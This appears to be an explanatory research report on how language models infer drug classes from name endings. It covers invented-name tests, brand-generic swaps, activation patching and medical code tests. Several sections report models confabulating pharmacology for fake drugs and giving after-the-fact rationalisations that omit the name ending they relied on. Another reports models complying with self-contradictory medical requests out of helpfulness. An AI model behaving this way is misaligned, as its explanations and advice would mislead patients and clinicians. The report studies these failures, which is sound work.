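| What kind of drug is it? | One that lowers blood glucose | Only through linked classes, such as ATC | A biguanide for diabetes |
| Which products contain it? | No answer | US products and brands | No answer |
| What strengths exist? | No answer | Yes, for US products | No answer |
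| How much should this patient take? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| What must the patient not take with it? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| How well does it work? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

RxNorm and ATC each provide a number that is easy to mistake for a recommended dose. RxNorm records that a 500 mg tablet exists, but one patient may take one a day and another four. The ATC index comes with a defined daily dose, 2 g for metformin, which is an assumed average for adults that statisticians use to add up consumption across countries. The centre that maintains the index does not intend this figure as a prescribing guide. A system that answered a dosing question with either number would be citing a real record that does not support the answer.

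Dosing has to come from the drug's label or a clinical guideline. The US label for metformin, for example, rules the drug out for patients with severely reduced kidney function, which its name, RxCUI and ATC code don't record. Interactions come from labels and specialised databases. NLM ran an interaction function alongside RxNorm for years but withdrew it in January 2024. Evidence of benefit comes from trials and from reviews such as Cochrane's, whose verdicts can be outdated, as the previous section described.

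Richer databases also need careful reading. DrugCentral's entry for xylometazoline gives a nasal dose of 0.8 mg and a table of side-effect statistics. Among patients on the drug, 26 had a rare spasm of the brain's blood vessels and 961 did not, compared with 2,632 and more than 63 million among everyone else. The imbalance is striking, but such tables draw on reports that people chose to file about suspected side effects. They can show that a link deserves study, but not that 26 in every 987 users will have the spasm. The entry also repeats WHO's definition of -azoline, "antihistaminics or local vasoconstrictors", which doesn't settle which kind of drug xylometazoline is.

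### A rule with exceptions or a list with gaps

A few hundred INN stems cover thousands of drugs, including some that no database lists yet. A reader who knows the stem -glipron can tell what class orforglipron belongs to the first time they see the name. RxNorm and ATC can't help with a new drug until someone has added it.

The rule always gives a class, for nystatin (an antifungal) as readily as for atorvastatin, and for an invented name as readily as for a real one. Experiments with invented drug names exploit the same weakness in language models. Learning the exceptions requires the stem book, which is a list that experts have to maintain and has all the drawbacks of the other lists. When exceptions matter, using the rule is therefore mostly the same as using a list.

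Errors in lists are easier to see. A missing entry produces no result, and a program can check the history of a retired RxCUI. Errors are harder to notice when an entry is correct but covers a slightly different question from the one asked. For example, the NHS entry for the antazoline eye drops marks them as a valid product to prescribe, but a note a few lines further down says that no actual products are available. A program that reads only the first field will tell a patient to ask for something no pharmacy can supply.

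Because names and codes are maintained separately, one can be used to check the other. If the stem and the ATC group indicate different classes, a person should review the answer before it goes out. This check would catch omeprazole misfiled as an antipsychotic. But it would also wrongly flag salbutamol, and it would miss antazoline misfiled as a decongestant, because its stem also fits that class.

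## Experiments with invented and swapped drug names

A model usually gives the same answer about a real drug whether it recalls facts about the drug or infers them from the name. An invented name rules out recall. For example, dimicillin does not exist, so a model that calls it a penicillin must have inferred that from the name or from hints in the question. Mo and colleagues based the first half of their study on this idea. They call the class part of a name the "affix" and the distinctive part the "stem", whereas WHO calls the class part the "stem".

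### Ampicillin, dimicillin, dimiglimto

The American Medical Association publishes a list of 655 name elements, each with a definition of its drug class and an example. For each element, Mo and colleagues prepared a set of three names:

| Name | Distinctive part | Class stem | What a model could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | real | real | Anything it learned about the drug, or the ending |
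| dimicillin | invented | real | The ending only |
| dimiglimto | invented | invented | Nothing |

The invented beginnings are pronounceable and roughly as long as the parts they replace. None appears in Wikipedia or the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The researchers also checked the first ten Google results for every fake name to make sure no medicine had that name. They dropped two real drugs with irregular names, which left 653.

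In the multiple-choice task, the model answered "What is dimicillin?" by choosing one of four options: the definition of the drug class that fits the name's ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, it answered a question such as whether dimicillin is effective for a given condition. GPT-5-mini wrote these questions about real drugs, and the researchers then replaced the real names with the invented ones.

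This kind of open-ended question names a disease and assumes the drug exists, so a model might accept any string of letters. The third name controls for that. If a model accepts dimicillin more often than dimiglimto, the ending accounts for the difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the open-ended answers, marking an answer "yes" if the model treated the name as a real medicine. Discussing the name in a medical context was enough, so an answer saying that dimicillin works poorly against pneumonia would count as a "yes". Two people labelled 300 of the answers by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 92.3%. The published precision and recall imply 23 mistakes, 18 in one direction and 5 in the other. Mo and colleagues don't specify which direction was which, so the acceptance rates could be slightly too low or slightly too high.

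The ten models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary and "Think" versions of OLMo-3-7B, and three medical models (MedGemma 1.5 4B, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Meditron3-7B). All are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026.

### How often the ending was enough

In both tasks, models gave more class-specific answers for invented names with real class stems than for fully invented names. In multiple choice, the effect was stronger in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B and the two Gemini models picked the matching definition for fake drugs more often than the 7B models did. An ending such as -cillin can mislead a model only if the model has learned what it means, and larger models have learned more endings.

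For three of the 7B models, Mo and colleagues also break the results down by category of drug. Adding the categories back together gives these approximate overall rates:

| Model | Picked the matching definition: real drugs | Same, fake drugs | Treated as a real medicine: real drugs | Same, fake drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43% | 23% | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54% | 25% | 74% | 36% |
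| Meditron3-7B | 63% | 33% | 86% | 71% |

The multiple-choice rates for fake drugs mean little unless they are compared with the rates for names like dimiglimto, because random guessing among four options would pick the matching definition 25% of the time. OLMo-3 classified only 55% of the real drugs as real, so its rejection of most fake names partly reflects a general tendency to reject names.

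Meditron3 is a version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained further on medical material, so the last two rows show roughly what that training did. Acceptance of real drugs rose by 12 points and acceptance of fake ones by 35, so the gap between them shrank from 38 points to 15. A user would rely on that gap to spot a drug that doesn't exist. HuatuoGPT, another medical model built on Qwen2.5, behaved similarly, and both often accepted even names like dimiglimto. Two models from one base are too few to show that medical fine-tuning generally has this effect. A plausible cause is that medical training text consists almost entirely of questions about drugs that exist, so a model would learn to treat any name in such a question as a drug.

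Prompting models to reason step by step about the evidence and give a short rationale helped somewhat. They chose "non-existent drug" more often and endorsed fewer fake drugs, but they also became slightly more likely to reject real ones. This tradeoff is hard to avoid for a model working from memory. Some real drug names, like the invented name dimicillin, never appear in OLMo-3's training text. A model can tell them apart by checking a maintained list, but not by being more cautious about unfamiliar names.

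### Tablecillin

Dimicillin sounds like a drug partly because "dimi" means nothing, so Mo and colleagues repeated the test with everyday objects in front of the class stem, as in "tablecillin". Models still tended to treat these names as medicines and make up pharmacology for them, although a reader would expect the word "table" to show that the name is fake. When the researchers removed the disease and the answer options and asked only "What is dimicillin?", models often still described a drug, so hints in the longer questions can't fully explain the errors. In these two variants, Meditron3 was again the most likely to accept the invented names as real, and the version of OLMo-3 that reasons before it answers was the least likely.

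How dependable any single ending is turns out to be a separate matter. For OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, the researchers attached ten different invented beginnings to each class stem and computed a margin for each name in the multiple-choice task:

m = p(matching definition) − max{p(non-existent), p(distractor)}

p is the probability the model assigns to an answer option, so m is positive when the matching definition has a higher probability than every other option. They called a class stem stable if the average of m over the ten names, minus one standard deviation, was above zero. A class stem with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 passes. If the standard deviation were 0.4, they would call the stem partial, meaning that the ending works with some beginnings and fails with others.

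The body of the paper reports that few class stems generalize stably, which is hard to reconcile with the "widespread stable generalization" that the appendix reports in OLMo-3. The table above favours the body's description, or at least rules out that most endings work reliably, because OLMo-3 picked the matching definition for fewer than a quarter of the fake names.

In both passages, the endings that work best belong to cancer drugs that inhibit a single named protein, such as PARP, EGFR, KRAS or MEK. This fits the pattern in WHO's stem book. An ending that stands for one molecular target supports a definite answer, unlike an ambiguous one such as -azoline.

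### Fake details with no class stem to read

Models also accept invented terms that have no drug ending. *Drug or Pokémon?*, a January 2026 preprint by Henry, Smith and colleagues, tested whether models can identify fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues, models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Nobody coined those names to sound like a drug class, and unlike "dimi" they are widely used online to mean something else. Their position in a list of medicines was apparently enough for models to accept them as drugs.

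In August 2025, a team led by Mahmud Omar published a broader test, which gave 300 fictional patient cases to six leading models. Each case contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

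Medical Economics (2025) reported that the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to about 83% of cases. In a second run, with one added line cautioning that some of the information might be inaccurate, GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%.

That drop is the most informative result in the study. The extra line contains no medical knowledge, so GPT-4o knew no more about serum neurostatin in the second round than in the first. More than half of its errors must therefore have come from going along with the question rather than from not knowing. The other 23% remained despite the warning.

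The same fault probably inflates the open-ended results for dimicillin, since those questions also assume that the drug exists. The comparison with dimiglimto is therefore more informative than any raw acceptance rate. Researchers at the same institution have since tested more than single made-up terms. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarises a February 2026 study that put more than a million prompts to nine models. The study found that the models can repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes or social-media posts.

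An invented term is a useful test only while it is unpublished. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes inventing a condition called bixonimania and posting preprints about it from a nonexistent university. A chatbot later suggested the condition to a user, but only after listing real possibilities. Dimicillin is now in a published paper with public code, so a model trained on text from 2027 may have learned about it.

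### Swapping one real name for another

A second kind of experiment replaces a drug's name with another name for the same drug. Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same substance, so a doctor who can answer an exam question about one can answer it about the other. In 2024 Gallifant, Chen and colleagues used this idea in a robustness test called RABBITS. They swapped brand and generic names in two standard sets of medical exam questions and had physicians check the changes. Scores fell by 1% to 10% across the open and commercial models they tested.

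The fall shows that those models had not firmly connected the two names, but it doesn't show that they lacked knowledge of the pharmacology. Gallifant and colleagues also raised the possibility that exam questions had leaked into the models' training text. A model that has memorised a question in its original wording will lose points when any word changes. The models are now at least two years old, so RABBITS is best read as a record of how they performed in 2024.

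*When helpfulness backfires*, from October 2025, reused the 550 brand and generic pairs to test whether models would refuse requests that contradict themselves, such as telling people to avoid a brand for safety reasons and take its generic equivalent instead. The researchers ranked the drugs by how often their generic names occur in four large collections of training text, so that they could sample both common and rare ones. According to Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, the study tested five models, all from the GPT and Llama families. The models did not reliably refuse, even when they had the information needed to identify the flaw. A model can therefore match a brand to its generic correctly and still write wrong advice, which a score on matching brands to generics would not reflect.

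Newer models still react to product names, although in a way that swap tests don't measure. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, covers about 880,000 drug recommendations from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 and MedGemma. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, but on average the models' first choice was one particular product 97.5% of the time. They tended to prefer the original brand to the generic versions, and the researchers warn that following this advice could raise drug costs considerably. Since the competing products share an active ingredient, pharmacology explains little of this preference. A likelier cause is how often each name occurs in training text. But preferring an expensive brand isn't a factual error, and it is unclear whether these models would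 lose points on a test like RABBITS.

### Accepting a fake drug and misjudging a real one

Invented-name tests measure whether a model will talk about a drug that doesn't exist. The results aren't an error rate for pharmacology, because there are no facts about a drug like dimicillin to get wrong. If a company registered that name, "a penicillin" would almost certainly be the correct class, and a pharmacist who had never seen the name would guess the same. The pharmacist would probably check before saying more, which most of these models couldn't do.

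The ending of a real drug's name is usually a helpful clue. A model that knew only that ampicillin ends in "-cillin" would still call it an antibiotic. But the ending can mislead, as with antazoline, and a model's acceptance of fake names is a poor predictor of such errors. OLMo-3 accepted 39% of the fake drugs in the open-ended task, compared with 71% for Meditron3, but OLMo-3 was the one that mistook antazoline for a decongestant. To test separately how much models rely on the endings of real drug names, Mo and colleagues replaced parts of the names and measured how the answer probabilities changed.

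*Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) provides some direct evidence of errors on real products. It finds that models rely too much on the names of Chinese drugs when they identify the ingredients. No rule requires those names to state the ingredients, so inferring them from the name is much less justified than it is with a stem like -cillin.

Brand names elsewhere pose the same problem, and current models have not solved it. *RxScribe Bench* (September 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude Opus 5 on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. The models had to supply each medicine's generic name, which the prescription doesn't contain. Over about 600 runs per model, fabrications about medicines ranged from 446 (Muse Spark 1.2) to 600 (GPT-5.6), or roughly 0.75 to 1 per run. The models more often made up an active ingredient for a medicine on the prescription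 than invented a whole drug, so a test that checks only whether a model can recognise a fake drug would miss the more common error.

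## Measuring whether a model knows a drug or reads its name

Tests with invented names show that a class stem can be enough for a model to produce an answer. They don't show how much the model relies on the stem when the drug is real, because it may know ampicillin well and also know what -cillin means. In the second half of their study, Mo and colleagues altered the names of the same 653 real drugs one part at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. They tested three open models with about seven billion weights each: OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meditron3, the version of Qwen2.5 with extra medical training.

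### Four versions of each name

The method compares the original name with three altered ones. For ampicillin they could look like this:

| Class stem | Distinctive part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| real | real | ampicillin |
| real | invented | dimicillin |
| invented | real | ampiglimto |
| invented | invented | dimiglimto |

The researchers made ten sets of invented name parts for every drug, matched in length to the real ones, so that no single invented string could decide the result. For each version they recorded a probability, p. In the multiple-choice task, p is the probability the model gives to the option that defines the class stem, out of four options, so it measures whether the model connects a name with the right class. In the open-ended task, p is the probability of "Yes" rather than "No", a proxy for whether the model treats the drug as real. Neither measures whether what the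 model writes about the drug is true.

Mo and colleagues call their three scores "affix", "stem" and "holistic". With WHO's meaning of "stem", the formulas are:

total signal = p(both real) − p(neither real)

class-stem score = [p(only class stem real) − p(neither real)] / total signal

distinctive-part score = [p(only distinctive part real) − p(neither real)] / total signal

whole-name score = [p(both real) − p(only class stem real) − p(only distinctive part real) + p(neither real)] / total signal

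The numerator of the whole-name score is the interaction term of a two-by-two experiment. It is the total signal minus what each part contributes alone, which leaves the signal that appears only when the right beginning and the right ending appear together. The three numerators add up to the total signal, so a drug's three scores always sum to 1. The researchers compute each score for each of the ten sets and then average the results.

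Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the class stem is real, 0.2 when only the distinctive part is real, and 0.1 when neither is. The total signal is the difference between the first and last of these, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The class-stem score is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75, so the name's ending accounts for three quarters of the signal. The distinctive-part score is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.125, and the whole-name score is (0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1)/0.8 = 0.125.

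Two thresholds sort the drugs into groups by their scores. A drug counts as "no signal" unless its average total signal, minus one standard deviation across the ten sets, is above 0.1. Each remaining drug joins the group with the highest score if that score exceeds the next one by at least 0.1, and otherwise counts as "mixed". If the ten sets agree closely, the drug in the example clears the first threshold and joins the class-stem group with a lead of 0.625. If its two middle probabilities were 0.15 and 0.12 instead, its whole-name score would be 0.91 and it would join the whole-name group. Mo and colleagues varied both thresholds and found that the overall pattern held.

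A high class-stem score shows that the ending of a drug's name is enough to answer the question, but the model may still know more about the drug. If dimicillin alone brought p to 0.9, ampicillin's class-stem score would be 1 even for a model that had memorised the drug's whole label, because there would be nothing left for that knowledge to add.

### How the 653 drugs divide

Each cell below gives the number of drugs in a group, then the share of its finished answers that the model got right. "Right" means the model picked the class stem's definition (multiple choice) or treated the drug as real (open-ended).

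| Model and task | Whole name | Class stem | No signal | Distinctive part | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, multiple choice | 115 (76%) | 120 (74%) | 384 (21%) | 11 (64%) | 23 (78%) |
| OLMo-3, open-ended | 172 (70%) | 80 (59%) | 334 (48%) | 34 (44%) | 33 (58%) |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 157 (79%) | 206 (80%) | 250 (13%) | 9 (89%) | 31 (71%) |
| Qwen2.5, open-ended | 187 (85%) | 110 (82%) | 258 (62%) | 60 (73%) | 38 (79%) |
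| Meditron3, multiple choice | 152 (89%) | 204 (85%) | 242 (24%) | 9 (56%) | 46 (91%) |
| Meditron3, open-ended | 97 (99%) | 39 (82%) | 474 (83%) | 23 (96%) | 20 (95%) |

In multiple choice, models scored about as well on drugs in the class-stem group as on drugs in the whole-name group, largely because of the answer key. Each drug is on the American Medical Association's list as the example of its class stem, and the correct option is that stem's definition, so a model that reads the ending correctly never loses a point. The result shows that these models know what many class stems mean, but it gives little evidence of how safe it is to rely on the ending.

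When the question changed from picking a class to discussing a treatment, the class-stem group shrank from 120 to 80 drugs for OLMo-3 and from 206 to 110 for Qwen2.5, and the whole-name group grew. Mo and colleagues infer that a name's ending is often enough to pick a category, while a question about a disease draws more on knowledge of the drug. That is plausible, but some of the shift may arise because p measures something different in the two tasks.

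A test with invented names gives another reason to doubt the open-ended class-stem group. The researchers repeated the calculation with names such as dimicillin in place of the real ones. In multiple choice, 58–70% of the class-stem drugs stayed in their group after losing the distinctive part of their names, and 74–82% of the whole-name drugs dropped to "no signal", as they should if the method works. In the open-ended task, all 653 invented names dropped to "no signal" for all three models. If class stems explained OLMo-3's acceptance of 80 real drugs, at least some invented names with the same endings should have kept a reliable signal.

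"No signal" is the largest group for OLMo-3, with 59% of the drugs in multiple choice and 51% in the open-ended task. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), an account of the study by Ai2, the institute that built OLMo-3, presents these figures as its main result. Ai2 describes the group as drugs the model showed no real sign of knowing. That description fits the multiple-choice result, where the three models picked the right definition for 13–24% of their no-signal drugs, no better than guessing among four options.

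It doesn't fit Meditron3's open-ended result, in which 474 drugs had no signal but the model still treated 83% of them as real. The total signal is a difference, so it disappears when a model accepts both ampicillin and dimiglimto. A missing signal can therefore come from ignorance or from accepting everything. It can also occur when the model has encoded a fact but fails to recall it, as Calderon and colleagues often saw with Wikipedia facts.

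Mo and colleagues compared the tokenizer's split of every drug name with the ideal split and found no significant link to the class-stem score for any model or task. A link would have suggested that tokenization could explain the scores, since a tokenizer might happen to split some names just before the class stem and so make the stem easier to use.

### Rare drugs, and what the model learns first

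OLMo-3's training text is public, so the researchers could compare each drug's scores with how often its name appears there. Ai2 reports that they searched the text with infini-gram, the institute's tool for finding exact phrases in very large collections. They left out the no-signal drugs, leaving 269 for multiple choice and 319 for the open-ended task. They made the comparison with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

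More frequent drugs had higher whole-name scores in both tasks (rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.19). They also had lower class-stem scores in multiple choice (the weak −0.21 mentioned earlier) and lower distinctive-part scores in the open-ended task (−0.22). These correlations remained after correcting for how strongly the model favoured the right answer for the real name, so they don't simply reflect that models are surer about famous drugs. But a rank correlation of 0.2 means that frequency accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranking. And because the three scores sum to 1, a rise in one means a fall in at least one other, so the positive and negative correlations are largely the same finding.

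In the frequency data, rarity is one modest influence on the shortcut, so those data don't support Ai2's statement that the team showed where it comes from. Better evidence comes from the intermediate versions of OLMo-3 that Ai2 saved during training and released. Mo and colleagues chose 50 drugs that the finished model recognised only by the whole name and 50 for which the ending was enough. They gave each saved version sentences such as "ampicillin is a type of …" and measured how much more probable the correct class definition was than a definition from another class.

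For the 50 ending-driven drugs, this preference appeared early in training and was almost as strong for invented names with the same endings. For the 50 whole-name drugs, it appeared later and only for the real names. This is probably because many drugs share an ending, as penicillins share -cillin, so a model is trained on many examples of the ending before it has had enough examples of any single unusual drug.

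### Explanations that leave out the ending

A user who reads "the ending -cillin suggests a penicillin" can see that the answer is an inference and check it. To measure how often models explain that they inferred an answer from a drug's ending, Mo and colleagues took 70 class-stem drugs for each model, and invented names with the same endings, and repeated the multiple-choice question, this time asking the model to explain its choice. Two annotators labelled the explanations independently and disagreed on one.

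| Model | Real drugs: picked the definition | Of these, cited the ending | Invented drugs: picked the definition | Of these, cited the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 56 of 70 | 3 | 26 of 70 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 51 of 70 | 3 | 41 of 70 | 8 |
| Meditron3 | 65 of 70 | 1 | 42 of 70 | 2 |

Mo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations. For the invented names this is hard to dispute, at least for Meditron3. Only the ending connects dimicillin with the penicillin definition, yet Meditron3 gave some other reason in 40 of its 42 explanations. OLMo-3 is a partial exception, because it cited the ending in nearly half the cases where it accepted an invented name's class.

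The real names are weaker evidence. A model that has learned that ampicillin is an antibiotic can answer from that knowledge and has no reason to mention -cillin. Leaving out the ending is misleading only if the model used it to reach the answer, and the class-stem label shows only that the ending would have been enough.

Longer answers contain more claims to check. Most of the open-ended answers about invented drugs borrowed claims from real medicines. In those answers, the model had usually taken the invented name for a brand or alias of a real drug and attributed that drug's properties to it. A good pharmacist does something similar when a patient misspells a drug's name, but says which drug they think the patient means.

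### Antazoline, seliciclib and two drugs the model knew

Facts can also pass from one real drug to another. Mo and colleagues illustrate this with OLMo-3's open-ended answers about four drugs:

| Drug | Class-stem score | Whole-name score | Their verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| antazoline | 2.27 | −1.52 | Mechanism of naphazoline |
| seliciclib | 1.43 | −0.52 | Facts from several other -ciclib drugs |
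| minocycline | 0.21 | 0.76 | Correct |
| zolpidem | 0.13 | 1.22 | Correct |

The formula allows scores above 1. If antazoline had a p of 0.5 and a fully invented name had 0.3, a class-stem score of 2.27 would put invented -azoline names at about 0.75. OLMo-3 was more likely to accept an invented drug with that ending than antazoline itself, so the real distinctive part of the name lowered acceptance.

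OLMo-3 carried its mistake about antazoline into its safety advice, warning of raised blood pressure and a fast heartbeat, which are hazards of drugs that narrow blood vessels. Antazoline raises other questions because doctors in some countries inject it to stop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, according to *From allergy to arrhythmia* (Wiedmann, Prodanova and colleagues, 2026). It was formerly a treatment for allergic conjunctivitis. Two randomised trials reported success in 72.2% and 63% of patients with atrial fibrillation.

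Wiedmann and colleagues tested antazoline on heart channels produced in frog eggs. It blocked hERG, a potassium channel that helps the heart reset between beats, and they advise careful checks on its safety for the heart's main pumping chambers. Even an expert couldn't get that warning from the stem -azoline or from antazoline's ATC codes. A model would have to look up a label or a paper about the drug.

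The stem -azoline covers both antihistamines and decongestants, so some confusion was likely. Seliciclib is a more instructive case because its ending is accurate. *Cyclin-Dependent Kinase Inhibitors as Marketed Anticancer Drugs* (Mariaule and Belmont, 2014) defines -ciclib as the stem for inhibitors of cyclin-dependent kinases (CDKs), enzymes that drive cell division, and seliciclib is one. There are many CDKs, however. Seliciclib blocks CDK2 at 0.1 micromolar and also acts on CDK7 and CDK9, but it affects CDK4 and CDK6 only above 100 micromolar, which makes it over a thousand times weaker against those two than against CDK2.

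Seliciclib's better-known relatives, palbociclib, ribociclib and abemaciclib, are selective for CDK4 and CDK6 and became breast cancer drugs. When asked whether seliciclib works for lung cancer, OLMo-3 described it as a CDK4/6 inhibitor and attributed breast cancer trials to it, including MONALISA, which tested ribociclib. It also gave ABT-199 as another name for seliciclib, but that is the development code of venetoclax, a leukaemia drug from a different family.

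OLMo-3 nevertheless concluded that there was no strong evidence for seliciclib in lung cancer, which is about right. A later review, *Cyclin-Dependent Kinase 4 and 6 Inhibitors in Cell Cycle Dysregulation*, reports that the best response in several lung cancer trials was stable disease, with no gain in the time before the cancer progressed. A grader who checked only the conclusion about lung cancer would have passed the answer, even though it also said that seliciclib "can be effective" in breast cancer, a claim based on another drug's trials.

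A high whole-name score doesn't guarantee an answer without errors either. OLMo-3 correctly describes what the sleeping pill zolpidem does, but it calls the extended-release version "Zolpimistine", a product that doesn't exist. The nearest real name is Zolpimist, a mouth spray. Minocycline and zolpidem are also much more familiar drugs than seliciclib, so four hand-picked answers aren't enough to separate the effect of the score from the effect of familiarity.

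### Where in the model the ending acts

The scores measure only the model's answers. To study what happens inside the model, Mo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in OLMo-3, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a second prompt that differs in one respect, overwriting the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. If the answer shifts towards that of the first prompt, the activations at that layer and token carried information that matters to the answer. The researcher repeats this for every layer and token.

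In this study, the first prompt contained a name with a real class stem, like dimicillin, and the second contained a wholly invented name, like dimiglimto. The two prompts had to line up token for token, which left 168 cases covering 56 class stems. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, restoring the activations at the last token of the drug's name had a large effect in about layers 2 to 10. In later layers, the effect moved to the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

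With Meditron3 in multiple choice, restoring the last token of the drug name at layer 4 raised the probability of the class definition by 0.18, while restoring the first token never raised it by more than 0.004. Restoring the final token of the prompt at layer 25 raised it by 0.27.

So these models seem to work out a class from the ending while they are still processing the name, then carry it forward to the point where they answer. Finding the class at the last token of the name is not very surprising, since the two prompts differ only in the ending, which includes that token. The depth is more informative, because the class has already begun to move to the rest of the prompt by about a third of the way through OLMo-3's layers.

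Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar depth with a different method in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama, which of two compounds belonged to a class, such as vasoconstrictors, and then swapped the class in the question. Patching the class name had an effect in the first ten layers, and the effect was strongest at the name's middle tokens rather than the last. Mo and colleagues patched drug names instead of class names, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to assume that drug knowledge is generally found at the last token of a name.

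Restoring the distinctive part alone did very little at any layer. This doesn't show that the models ignore it because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, copying a good activation into a bad run finds only what is sufficient by itself. If an answer needs two things at once, restoring either one changes nothing. This applies to drugs in the whole-name group, whose distinctive part works only together with the ending. When Mo and colleagues patched in the full real name, whole-name drugs gained more than they had from the ending alone, while class-stem drugs gained almost nothing extra. That agrees with the scores but isn't independent support for them, because the researchers had sorted the drugs into groups by the same answer probabilities.

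*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results can depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and measure the effect.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends replacing words with other words, as Mo and colleagues did, over adding random noise, and gives tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption push a model into unnatural behaviour. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, proved for simplified connections that patching one place at a time can miss effects that arise only when two places change together. In real models, including Qwen3-8B, they found that such patching never missed these effects completely but often detected them only weakly. Patching results are therefore more trustworthy for showing where a drug name's ending acts than for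 showing where the rest of the name has no effect.

Mo and colleagues also tried to control the shortcut. They searched OLMo-3's layers for a single direction, a fixed pattern of change to the activations, that controls whether the model accepts or rejects an invented name. They trained it on pairs of names with the same class stem, one the model had accepted and one it had called non-existent. The search worked best in layers 7 to 10 and failed after layer 17.

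Pushing the activations along this direction at layer 8 made the model reject 84% of the invented names it had strongly accepted. Pushing them the opposite way made it accept 76% of those it had strongly rejected, and a random direction had almost no effect. The test used only invented names, 150 in total, so it doesn't show whether pushing a model towards rejection would also make it deny that real drugs exist. That is a serious risk, because prompts that made models more cautious about fake drugs also made them reject more real ones.

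### When reading the name is a fault

Ai2 notes that a drug name's ending carries true information about the drug's class, so relying on it isn't necessarily a problem. The concern is that a model may use the ending in place of facts about the particular drug. With seliciclib, for example, the model inferred the correct class from the ending but filled in the target, the trials and the benefit from other drugs.

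How often that happens with real drugs is unknown. The accuracy figures measure whether models choose the right class and accept the drug as real, and the only evidence that models attribute one real drug's facts to another is two answers from one model. A fair test would have experts check the facts in open-ended answers about all 80 class-stem drugs and all 172 whole-name drugs. If the answers about class-stem drugs contained many more errors, the scores could identify the drugs for which a lookup matters most.

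The list of names probably understates the danger. The American Medical Association chose each drug to illustrate a class stem, so a drug with a misleading ending, like nystatin, is less likely to be on it. On the other hand, these are small models, and stronger ones know more individual drugs, though they also know more endings, as the tests with invented names showed. Results from three 7B models don't show which kind of knowledge grows faster.

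The method also needs the probabilities behind an answer, which the companies that sell the strongest models mostly don't provide, so GPT-5-mini and the two Gemini models have no scores even though they were included in the invented-name tests. An outsider can still test a closed model by swapping the parts of a name, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this takes far more queries and can miss shifts too small to change what the model writes.

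## Tests in which models must give a code

Tests that ask for a code give the most reliable counts of confabulation in medicine. A code such as R01AC04 either is or isn't in the ATC index, so a program can check thousands of answers against the official file in seconds. A paragraph about antazoline has to be judged claim by claim, and judges disagree. Code tests also distinguish codes that don't exist from real codes that belong to something else. Their drawback for this report is that most cover diagnoses, procedures and laboratory tests, and only a few cover drugs.

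### How a model writes an identifier

A model writes a code as it writes prose, one token at a time. The tokenizer might split 38341003, the SNOMED CT code for high blood pressure, into 383, 410 and 03. If a code occurs thousands of times in the training text, the most probable tokens are usually the right ones. For a rare code, the model still produces something of about the right length with the right kinds of characters, but it may be the wrong code. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) adds that tokenization groups a code's characters without regard to the coding system's structure, which hides that structure from the model.

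Nobody can work out a SNOMED CT number from the concept's meaning, because the digits contain no information about it, according to SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation*. The last digit is a check digit, and the two before it show whether the number belongs to a concept, a description or a relationship. If a national body or a company issued the number, it also contains seven digits that identify the issuer. SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* gives the lowest possible concept number as 100005, which consists of the item number 100, then 00 for "concept", then the check digit 5.

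SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* describes the test. A program reads the number from right to left, keeping a running value that starts at zero. It replaces each digit using a table that depends on the digit's position, then combines the result with the running value using a ten-by-ten multiplication table. The number passes if the final running value is zero. For 100005 the running values are 5, 9, 4, 7, 3 and 0, so it passes. For 100006 they are 6, 5, 0, 8, 4 and 1, so it cannot be a SNOMED identifier.

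SNOMED International chose this check to catch typing errors. It catches every error in a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits, and misses 2–3% of the mistakes people typically make. Invented numbers pass more often, about one time in ten when a model guesses the last digit, because exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes for any given beginning. A number that passes may still belong to no concept, or to the wrong one.

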